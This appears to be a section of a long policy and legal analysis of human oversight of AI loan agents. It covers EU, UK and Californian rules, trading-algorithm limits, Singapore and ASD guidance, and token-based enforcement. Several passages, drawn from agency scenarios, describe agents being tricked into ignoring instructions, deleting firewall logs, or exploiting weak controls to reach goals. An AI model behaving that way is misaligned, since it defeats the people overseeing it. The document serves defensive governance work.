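Article 14 and Article 26(2) depend on each other. An officer reviewing a score needs both the reasons for it and enough training to understand them, including what a debt ratio is. When oversight fails, the provider can therefore say that it supplied the tools, while the lender can say that nobody could have used them. An authority would need the technical documentation and the lender's training and staffing records to decide between them.

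Authority is probably the hardest of these qualities to judge from documents. A job description may allow the officer to reverse any refusal, while his bonus falls whenever a loan he approved this way defaults. The Act also does not specify whether "support" means a colleague to consult, access to the original bank statements, or enough staff to keep the queue manageable. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

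### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only provision in Article 14 that specifies a number of overseers and makes human confirmation a condition of acting.

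The two-person rule is less demanding in practice than it sounds. According to recital 73 of the Act, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and automatically recording their separate verifications in the system's logs can be enough. The two people may also make the same mistake if they look at the same poor photograph and both know that the software found a match.

The two-person rule has a broad exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most obvious users of this technology, so a member state that uses the exception widely could remove the safeguard from many of the cases with the gravest consequences while keeping it for less serious ones, such as a shop misidentifying a customer.

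### When a decision is "solely" automated in the EU

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the recitals is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed only with safeguards, and only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

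Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines they endorsed in 2018, European data protection authorities took the view that human review takes a decision outside the article only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. On that view, a lender could not avoid Article 22 by having someone press a key before each letter goes out. The Court of Justice has since held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so having a person approve the final decision does not always avoid Article 22.

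The EU is considering an amendment to Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus on data rules, which is separate from the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. The Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22(1) with a statement of when solely automated decisions are allowed. Under its proposal, a decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions and could make human intervention a formality.

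Member states have resisted part of the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, because it appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22. A later compromise of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also appears to keep the article worded as a right. But its recitals retain the Commission's point about contracts, so the fact that a human could make the decision would not by itself prevent a lender from automating it. The compromise text does not define "solely".

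This change is still a proposal, and the existing Article 22 applies until it takes effect. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

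### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced the UK's version of the rule, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

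Under the new text, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but it lets the government specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement, so ministers could tighten or loosen the test without a new statute.

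For now, the details come from draft guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) on 31 March, consulted on it until 29 May, and still listed it as a draft in June. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* summarises the draft's criteria for a meaningful review. The reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system does not count as involvement, because that work takes place before any real decision. The engineer who set the loan agent's cut-off score therefore does not count as involved in refusing the woman's application, even though his choice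 may have decided it.

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a commentary for employers, explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have authority to change the outcome. An officer who checks refusals only after the letters have gone out might still correct mistakes, but would not meet the first requirement because the automated decision would already have taken effect.

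UK law now permits most automated decisions, so a lender has less reason to pretend that a person was involved. It can automate openly and provide the required safeguards. A lender faces greater legal risk if it sincerely believes its officer's review is meaningful and provides no safeguards for automated decisions, but the regulator later disagrees that the review was meaningful.

### California's three conditions

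California gives the most concrete definition of the three. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the conditions for human involvement in section 7001(e). The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
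- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

A business must meet all of these conditions. If it misses one, the decision counts as made without human involvement, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. The condition about other information matters most here. An officer who studies the score for ten minutes but never opens the applicant's file has not met it.

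An earlier draft of the definition also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision, so a lender could not have avoided the rules by adding a competent reviewer. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the text in May 2025, after broad criticism. Under the final version, a lender can rely heavily on a score without falling under the rules on automated decisions, as long as the reviewer meets the conditions.

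The rules cover significant decisions, including decisions to provide or deny lending services. However, the underlying privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers. An ordinary consumer loan application may well fall under that exemption, so the loan case illustrates how the Californian test works, but the test may not apply to a particular lender.

### The officer who approves every refusal

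Suppose the lender's officer clicks "approve" on every refusal the agent sends him for a year. The table applies each test to two versions of this officer, one who does not read the files and one who reads them carefully and agrees. The second officer is assumed to be competent and to have real authority.

| Rule | What it asks | He clicks without reading | He reads each file and agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
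| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Can he understand, interpret and override the system, and has the lender given him competence, training, authority and support? | Possible breach by the provider, the lender or both, depending on why he does not read | No sign of a breach |
| GDPR, Article 22(1) | Does the decision rest solely on automated processing? | Almost certainly yes | Probably not, unless the score had in effect settled the matter |
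| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Was there meaningful human involvement? | Almost certainly not | Probably yes |
| California, section 7001(e) | Did he interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision? | No, because he analysed nothing | Yes |

The data protection tests give a fairly clear answer in both cases, but the AI Act does not. If the officer ignores the files because he has only forty seconds for each, the lender has probably failed to support him. If he has plenty of time, good training and a clear screen, but is lazy, the provider may have done everything Article 14 requires. The lender would still have to explain why it didn't notice, or why it kept him in the job after it did.

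The two officers are hard to tell apart because they produce the same record of approvals. A lender that wants to show genuine review needs other evidence, such as which documents the officer opened, how long he kept them open and what reasons he wrote down. This is a practical reason to log the overseer as well as the agent, but it also means monitoring an employee closely, which raises data protection questions.

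The result is slightly perverse for the woman who complains, because she loses the special rights that Article 22 attaches to automated decisions if the officer read her file carefully. If he approved the decision without properly reviewing it, she has those rights but must first find out that he did so, and the lender holds the evidence.

### Human involvement does not change the risk class

Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines of May 2026, the officer's review does not remove the agent from the AI Act's high-risk class. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, this is because a system is high-risk due to its intended purpose and area of use, which adding a person does not change.

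This blocks the strategy that works under data protection law. An officer's careful review can take a refusal outside Article 22, but the agent behind it remains high-risk, and the duties on logging, documentation and oversight still apply. Otherwise, a lender could appoint an officer to satisfy the oversight rules and then claim that his involvement exempted its system from them.

It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version of the guidelines. On this point the draft probably adds little to the Act itself, since Annex III defines the high-risk uses by purpose, without reference to who signs the letter. The draft also covers only classification. Any detail on oversight would belong in the further guidelines that the Commission plans on complying with the high-risk requirements.

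### Time, workload, override rates and competence

None of these laws sets a minimum time for each case or a maximum workload. An officer who works 450 minutes a day could spend five minutes on each of 90 refusals, or one minute on each of 450. Even without a legal limit, an authority could condemn the extremes, because nobody can analyse a twenty-page file in four seconds. It would find times in the middle of the range much harder to judge, because cases differ. Two minutes may be plenty if the applicant is under 18 but far too short if she is self-employed with an irregular income.

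An acceptable override rate is also missing, and one would be hard to set. Suppose 2% of the agent's refusals are wrong and a perfect reviewer catches every error. The chance that a batch of 50 refusals contains no errors is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, so a reviewer with no overrides after 50 files may be doing excellent work. After 500 files, the chance falls to 0.98<sup>500</sup>, or roughly one in 24,000, and having no overrides is strong evidence that he isn't checking the files.

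But this inference works only if somebody knows the agent's error rate, and the lender may not. If only one refusal in 10,000 is wrong, even 500 approvals in a row prove nothing. Officers could also meet a legal minimum override rate by reversing correct refusals at random. A low override rate is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a test of compliance.

The four laws cover competence in more detail, but none requires a particular qualification, examination or certificate. A lender could present a certificate from a one-hour online course, but that would prove only that the officer attended. The lender would have better evidence if it placed files with known errors in the officer's queue and counted how many he found. Article 26(2) does not expressly require such a test, but a lender that ran one would be in a much stronger position than a lender that had only certificates.

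These qualities can also conflict. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect California's authority condition to push reviews towards relatively senior staff. Senior staff cost more per hour and usually have other work, so a lender that assigns reviews to them may get reviewers with more authority but less time for each file. A junior officer with fewer files and explicit power to reverse decisions might review better, if his managers let him use that power.

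### Overseeing an agent that works faster than a person

Speed makes all of this harder. If the loan agent handles 200 applications an hour and makes 30 tool calls for each, it makes 100 calls a minute, which no officer can follow as they happen. Article 14 still requires that people can oversee the system effectively during the period in which it is in use.

On a strict reading, a system that works faster than its overseers can follow fails this requirement, and the provider must slow it down or make it wait. A looser reading relies on the rule that oversight must match the system's autonomy and context, and would let people supervise results, alerts and samples instead of individual steps. The looser reading seems more plausible, because almost all software works faster than people and the legislators can hardly have meant to exclude it. Even then, reading a weekly summary of an agent's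 work would not meet the requirement, because it does not put a person in a position to intervene while the agent operates.

Human intervention can wait longer when an action can be undone. Article 14 refers to reversing an output, and a lender can reverse a mistaken refusal the next morning, though the applicant may already have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate. The lender may not be able to recover money that the agent has paid to a fraudster. An overseer needs to act before such actions occur, in practice by limiting what the agent may do alone.

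A provider could also use a second AI system to monitor the first and send suspicious cases to the officer. Article 14 doesn't prohibit this, but it requires oversight by natural persons, so the second system can assist the officer but not replace them. The lender would also need to know what kinds of cases the second system misses, because an officer who sees only the cases it selects is unlikely to discover them.

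If the lender's officer reviews 5% of refusals, this may be reasonable oversight of the system under the AI Act. But the other 95% involve no human, so for data protection purposes they are solely automated, and reviewing the sample does not take them outside Article 22.

### Should the law set thresholds?

There are serious reasons to leave these matters to context. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover credit scorers, exam-marking software, border control tools and components of medical devices, and no single time requirement would suit them all. Fixed numbers also encourage people to do only what the number requires. If the law demanded three minutes per file, some lenders would set the software to unlock the "approve" button after three minutes, and the officer would spend the time on something else. A general standard lets an authority disregard such workarounds and ask whether the officer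 could have changed the result.

Critics answer that a standard without thresholds mostly benefits the organisation that applies it. The lender decides how many files the officer receives, what counts as training and whether the results are good enough, and lenient choices save it money. An authority may examine those choices only years later, after a complaint. *Humanwashing* found the meaning of "effective oversight" uncertain, which also makes the duty hard to enforce.

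Some evidence suggests that vague standards lead to uneven practice. In a draft impact assessment for its new guidance, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This is a reason to doubt that organisations will agree on their own about what is adequate, though it doesn't prove that their oversight is nominal, since they may differ for good reasons.

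The critics are more convincing about accountability than about numbers. A law could leave the figures open and still require each deployer to set its own in advance, such as a maximum number of files per officer per day. The deployer would have to give reasons for the limit and record how often officers exceeded it. An authority could then check whether a lender kept to the limits it had set, and challenge them if they were too generous. Article 26(2) does not clearly require this. The Commission's planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements could recommend it before the duties begin to apply to credit scoring in December 2027, but guidelines alone could not make it binding.

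## How laws and guidance limit what an AI system may do alone

Legislators and regulators restrict particular aspects of what a system does, though statutes rarely use the term "bounded autonomy". The restrictions are scattered across financial regulation, product law and voluntary guidance. The table shows the main kinds, with invented examples for the loan agent.

| What the limit restricts | Example for the loan agent |
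|---|---|
| Tasks | It may assess consumer loans but not mortgages |
| Tools and data | It may read a credit report but not edit the customer database |
| Size | It may offer loans of up to €2,000 |
| Reversibility | It may save a draft offer but not pay out money |
| Duration | Its access to a file ends when the application closes |
| Approval points | An officer must confirm every refusal |
| Continued operation | An officer can halt it at any moment |

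Most of these limits work even when nobody is watching. Software can reject every tool call that breaks a rule, even at 100 calls a minute, which is too fast for an officer to follow.

### Trading rules older than AI agents

Some of the most concrete limits in EU law apply to software that trades shares and other financial instruments. They are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), which became Regulation 2017/589, known to regulators as RTS 6.

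Article 8 requires an investment firm, before it deploys a trading algorithm, to set limits on the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions the strategy may build up, and the number of trading venues it uses. Article 15 adds checks on each order before it reaches the market, including a permitted price range and a maximum value. It also requires the system to count repeated executions of a strategy and, after a preset number, to switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

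Under RTS 6, each firm sets its own figures for these limits, taking account of its capital, strategy and risk tolerance. Lawmakers could treat loan officers' workloads the same way.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, distinguishes soft blocks from hard blocks. A soft block warns the trader that an order is approaching a limit, and the trader may override it. A hard block stops the order, and the trader may not lift it alone or avoid it by splitting the order into smaller pieces that each fit under the limit. Under RTS 6, a firm may still submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only for a specific trade, and only after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

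Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately, in an emergency, any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all venues. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". ESMA (2017) said that, in practice, the rule does not require a single button that cancels everything. But the firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without that information, it could not stop one faulty algorithm and leave the others running.

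The kill function cannot undo a completed trade. If an algorithm buys €5 million of the wrong shares before anyone reacts, the firm owns them. RTS 6 allows up to five seconds for an alert to appear, which is a long time for trading software, so firms have to rely mainly on limits on each order to prevent such losses.

Even these rules have not produced uniform practice. A 2024 supervisory exercise, which followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, found that most firms had adopted pre-trade controls. However, ESMA reports that firms often implemented and governed these controls differently, and not always robustly.

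### The AI Act's stop button

The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 8 of RTS 6. Article 14(4)(e) of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to intervene in a system's operation, or to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement, like the others in Article 14(4), applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

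Recital 73 comes closer to requiring limits. Under it, oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that the system has built-in operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to the human operator. But recitals help interpret a law and do not themselves create duties, and Article 14 does not repeat the wording about constraints. A provider could therefore argue that its loan agent complies without any cap on the size or number of its decisions. An authority could reply that nobody can effectively oversee an agent that can raise its own limits.

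The Act does not define a safe state either, but draft European standards address this gap. Halting a loan agent mid-task could leave a refusal in the lender's records that the applicant never receives, or an offer sent without a matching contract. A sensible safe state for this agent would keep every unfinished application open, hold all letters and payments, and give an officer a list of the interrupted files. RTS 6 addresses the same problem in financial markets by requiring firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

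The two regimes also cover different software. Trading algorithms must have preset limits, but they need not meet Article 14 because, as ESMA notes, AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act. The Act applies Article 14 to loan agents without requiring preset limits. This difference probably has more to do with history than with risk. Regulators wrote the trading rules for fast software that acts directly on a market, whereas the AI Act's drafters mostly had in mind systems that give a person a prediction or a score.

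### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, calls it the first of its kind. The framework guides organisations that build or buy agents, but creates no legal duties. The newest version appears to be 1.5, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA)'s *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published it on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies and updated it on 5 June.

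The framework separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A lender can restrict one without restricting the other. For example, a loan agent may need considerable freedom to interpret a self-employed applicant's income, but it can do that with read-only access.

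An organisation should first decide whether an agent suits the task. To assess the impact of a failure, IMDA lists the tolerance for error, the agent's access to sensitive data and external systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its actions can be reversed. Failure becomes more likely with greater autonomy, a more complex task and more exposure to untrusted outside data. Version 1.5 of the framework added the complexity of the whole system and reliance on agents from other companies. Refusing loans carries considerable risk on several of these factors. But the framework has no scoring formula or cut-off, so two lenders could consider the same factors and reach opposite conclusions.

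IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires ("least privilege"), setting fixed procedures for routine work, and having a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. Where possible, software should enforce the limits. Withholding a payments tool is a stronger limit than instructing the agent not to use it, because the agent may misread the instruction or an attacker may trick the agent into ignoring it.

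#### Choosing the approval points

IMDA suggests that organisations consider human approval in four situations:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a high-risk field
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- actions that the user has chosen to control, such as purchases above a certain amount

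Sending communications counts as irreversible, so a lender that followed this list literally would have an officer approve every refusal letter, which the AI Act does not require.

The framework also calls for approval requests that are short and make the risk clear, instead of presenting the officer with a long log. The person reviewing a complex plan may need to edit it before the agent continues. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification for approving as well as for rejecting. In the loan case, confirming a refusal would then take as much work as reversing it. If the approval system fails or nobody is available, the agent should not act.

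Dayos, an automation company, shows how this can work for internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

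Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents in a setting closer to the loan case. The agents read tax and property documents and draft a memo on the source of a customer's wealth. They cannot start work on their own or make credit decisions, and a person validates the memo.

These case studies come from the companies involved and contain little information about errors. They show that organisations can build such limits, but they are weak evidence that the limits prevent harm.

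#### Assigning responsibility

According to IMDA, the deploying organisation and the people who oversee its agents remain accountable for what the agents do. Senior leaders decide the permitted uses and the limits on data access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and try to break them, and users follow the rules and report faults. Contracts with suppliers should set out obligations on matters such as security and data protection. If a supplier cannot offer adequate logs or access controls, the organisation should consider another product or give the agent a narrower task.

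Spreading responsibility over four groups can leave nobody answerable for the agent as a whole. In a case study on report-writing agents, PwC Singapore avoids this by naming a "use case owner", who confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for it. A lender could do the same for its loan agent, as long as the owner had the power to suspend the agent.

### Advice from cybersecurity agencies

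Six national agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US take a more cautious position in their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026. They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and ask organisations to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of automating it.

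A lender that followed this advice would not let an agent refuse loans at all, although the AI Act allows it. The same document recommends human approval for high-stakes actions. Agents that did only low-risk work would rarely need such approval, so the agencies presumably expect some organisations to give agents riskier work than they advise. In July, ASD (2026) repeated the recommendation on approval and added that organisations should start with low-risk uses before expanding an agent's powers.

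The guidance also recommends that several agents approve an action when the stakes are moderate. When the stakes are high, a person must approve it as well. This saves human attention for the decisions that most need it, but several agents may not catch many more errors than one. Two agents that each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they run on the same model and miss the same errors.

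### NIST's work on agent identity

To enforce a limit on an agent, software must identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. The most relevant part of NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative addresses this problem. In February 2026, NIST released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

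The proposed NIST project would adapt existing standards to AI agents instead of inventing new ones, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. One candidate is OAuth, a widely used protocol that lets an application act for a user with limited permissions and without the user's password. The project would also examine logs that trace an action to the agent that took it and to the person who delegated the authority.

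NIST does not appear to have issued finished guidance on agent permissions, so a lender cannot yet point to a NIST standard for them. The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

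Limiting what an agent may do alone is difficult partly for technical reasons. IMDA observes that current systems usually assign fixed permissions to one identifiable user. An agent, however, may act for several people with different rights, or create other agents to do part of its work. Someone then has to decide whether each new agent inherits all the permissions of the agent that created it.

### How software enforces the limits

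An agent usually acts by sending a request to a tool, such as a credit bureau's database or a payment system. Engineers can place a checking program between the agent and the tool. The agent presents a token, a digital pass that identifies the agent and states what it may do. The program checks the request against the token and the current rules, then allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to review.

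A well-designed token is narrow and short-lived. For the loan agent, it could cover one applicant and three tools for one hour. IMDA recommends that an agent be unable to pass on its permissions, and that a user be unable to give it more access than the user has. The joint guidance adds that agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

The checks have to run on every call. ASD describes a scenario in which an organisation grants a customer-service agent broad access at start-up and never checks that access again. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on the old approval. The attacker can then use sensitive account functions and move on to the billing and refund agents. Checking each request and separating the agents from one another would have made the attack harder.

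A spending cap works only if the software keeps an accurate running total. Suppose an agent has a daily cap of €10,000, has already spent €9,000, and submits two payments of €800 at the same time. If the software checks both against the old total before recording either, both go through and the agent has spent €10,600. RTS 6 addresses a similar problem in trading by requiring firms to include each order in their limit calculations immediately.

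At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's collection of cases, the human resources director issues a new credential for each monthly payroll run. The credential caps the run at base salaries plus a margin and specifies which employee records the agent may use. Protected hardware blocks any action outside those terms and records the attempt. The agent never receives the salaries or bank details, so it cannot leak them.

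Revoking permission during a task may not take effect immediately, because some tools accept a token until it expires, even if somebody has cancelled it centrally. With five-minute tokens and 100 calls a minute, as many as 500 more calls could go through after an officer presses stop. The checking program can prevent this by looking up each call's token in a live list of cancelled tokens. This adds a short delay, and the lender must decide what happens when the list is unavailable. Blocking the call is safer, but then a fault in the list stops all lending.

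None of these controls establishes that a permitted action is a good idea. In another scenario from ASD, an organisation gives a software-updating agent permission to change files across its computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions cover both. A narrower permission would have prevented the agent from deleting the logs, but someone would have had to anticipate the problem. After an agent exceeded its limits, ASD (2026) warned in August that agents may also exploit software flaws or weak controls to reach a goal.

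### Three actions by the loan agent

Suppose the woman applies for a €4,000 loan, and the lender has set up its agent this way. The agent first requests her credit report. The token covers her file and the credit bureau's tool, and she has agreed to the search, so the checking program allows the request without involving a person. The log records the request, the token and the time.

The report shows an unpaid debt, and the agent prepares a refusal. The lender requires an officer to approve refusals, so the program holds the letter and sends him a short summary with the debt, its source and a link to the full file. The letter goes out if he approves it, and the application stays open if he does not respond by the end of the day. The software cannot ensure that his review is meaningful.

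Suppose the agent notices that the unpaid debt is linked to a different date of birth. To check whether the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, it tries to open that person's file. The program blocks the call because the token covers only one applicant. This protects the other person's privacy, but it stops the agent from checking for a mistake that could lose the woman her loan. A good design would therefore send the blocked request and the reason for it to the officer, who may have lawful access to both files. If the program only returned an error, the agent might go on treating another person's debt as hers.

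### Autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires weapon designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. Its limits on time and place are more concrete. A system must complete an engagement within the period and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input.

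International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft the rules, but governments have not decided whether they will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

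### Which actions are consequential?

Guidance for civilian agents relies heavily on similar terms. The joint guidance refers to "high stakes" and "low-risk" tasks, and Singapore's framework refers to "high-stakes" and "irreversible" actions. Both documents give examples but no test for deciding borderline cases.

Reversibility is often a matter of degree, although it looks like the most objective criterion. Dayos fully automates access requests because someone can reverse a mistake. But if an agent gives the wrong employee access to a folder for an hour, he still knows what he read after the access is removed. Dayos also bars the agent from modifying permissions, though the person who receives access may see little difference between a modified permission and an approved request. The company may distinguish the two clearly in its internal rules, but its published description does not explain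 how.

Reading data can have consequences too. In some countries, a lender's credit search leaves a mark on the applicant's file that other lenders can see. If a software error makes an agent with read-only access run the search five times, the applicant's next application may be harder.

Requiring approval whenever there is doubt quickly becomes counterproductive, because people who receive hundreds of requests stop reading them. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, reduced the burden on people approving its coding agents' actions by letting the agents run some commands freely in an isolated environment. Similarly, a lender could let its agent test calculations on a copy of a file without approval, and require approval only when the result would affect the applicant.

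### When several agents share a task

Limits on individual agents do not automatically limit the group. Five agents with a cap of €10,000 each can spend €50,000 together. In trading, RTS 6 addresses this by requiring controls, where appropriate, on the exposure of individual traders, desks and the whole firm. The AI Act contains no comparable rule for agents.

Permissions can combine in the same way. One agent may be able to read applicants' bank statements but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read statements. If the first agent can pass text to the second, together they can leak a statement, even though each limit looks sensible by itself. IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured requests instead of free text, and that organisations restrict shared memory. It also recommends testing the agents together, since some failures do not appear when each runs alone.

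This leaves open who sets the combined limit when the agents belong to different companies. The lender's agent may query an agent at the credit bureau, which may consult a third, and no participant sees the whole chain. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, avoids much of this problem by confining agents built into its suppliers' software to those suppliers' own systems by default. But those agents then cannot carry out tasks across several systems, and such tasks are one of the main reasons for using agents.

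### When permitted steps add up to harm

A lender may require an officer to approve every refusal and still end up with unapproved refusals. Suppose its AI agent may, without approval, ask applicants for more documents, set a two-day deadline and close incomplete applications. An applicant in hospital for three days misses the deadline, and the agent closes her file. The agent has followed every rule, but she has no loan and no officer has looked at her case.

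This resembles the trader who splits a large order to stay under a hard block's limit, except that the agent need not intend to evade anything. The lender could prevent it by tying approval to the outcome, so that an officer must confirm any application that ends without an offer. ESMA's ban on splitting orders follows similar reasoning. But rules of this kind cover only the outcomes that someone has thought to list.

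ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations may add up to a material change in an algorithm's output that the firm has never tested. A lender that adjusts its agent's prompt every week could have the same problem, even if each adjustment is too small to trigger a review.

It can then be difficult to tell who is responsible. In a scenario from ASD, several agents plan, retrieve information and carry out a payment, and the result is wrong. Because their logs are fragmented and each agent had only a limited role, the organisation cannot tell which component or design choice caused the error. In the hospital example, the supplier built the closing function, a manager set the two-day deadline, and the agent decided to request the document, and each of these choices might be reasonable on its own.

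Under Article 4 of RTS 6, part of EU trading law, an investment firm remains fully responsible for its obligations when it buys or outsources software. ESMA adds that the firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. If one firm generates orders and another executes them, the executing firm must comply, and so must the firm generating them if it also engages in algorithmic trading.

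In lending, this approach would give the woman and the regulator one company to pursue, and give the lender a reason to examine the combined effect of the steps it permits. But the lender may know little about how a purchased agent works, and would bear the cost of its supplier's mistakes. It could try to recover that cost under its contract, though a small lender may lack the bargaining power to get good terms. The AI Act instead gives providers and deployers separate duties. If each has met its own, the Act does not clearly make either responsible for the combined result.

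## What rights people have to challenge an AI-assisted decision

A borrower who is refused a loan can make little use of a right of appeal if she does not know that software assessed her, or is not given a reason she can dispute. Most laws on automated decisions provide only some of what a person needs to challenge one. The AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation but not to a review of the decision. Colorado's new law provides for a review, but only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable.

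A complete challenge has five steps:

1. The person learns that an AI system played a part in the decision.
2. She gets an explanation.
3. She submits a challenge, with any evidence of her own.
4. Somebody who can change the result reviews it.
5. If the decision was wrong, she gets a remedy, such as a new decision or compensation.

Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), points out in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation of an AI-assisted decision before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

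### The GDPR and consumer credit law

Article 22(3) of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's consent. The company must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the automated decision instead, that statute must provide the safeguards.

Article 15(1)(h) requires the company to tell her, on request, whether it takes solely automated decisions about her, and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. It has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. The same deadline applies to a request for human intervention, but the company arguably only has to report by then what action it has taken, so a slow review could continue past the deadline.

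If a loan applicant can't resolve her complaint with the company, she can go to court or complain to a data protection authority, which must update her within three months. She can also claim compensation for damage caused by a GDPR infringement, but the GDPR offers no compensation for a poor lending decision that complies with it.

Most of these rights no longer apply once a person has genuinely taken part in the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive fills much of this gap for loans. Its Article 18 applies when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, even if a loan officer was involved. The borrower may ask for a clear explanation, express her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her application must tell her about the automated processing and how to contest the result. Member states had to apply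 these rules from 20 November 2026, but a borrower in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for them.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act covers

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. As the European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right has four conditions:

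- the system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure
- the deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person
- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights

Credit scoring meets the first condition, while a medical device that is high-risk only under Annex I does not. Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, such as a loan refusal that an officer studied carefully. The fourth condition refers to what the applicant considers harmful, which makes it harder for a lender to dismiss her request by arguing that nobody has a fundamental right to a loan.

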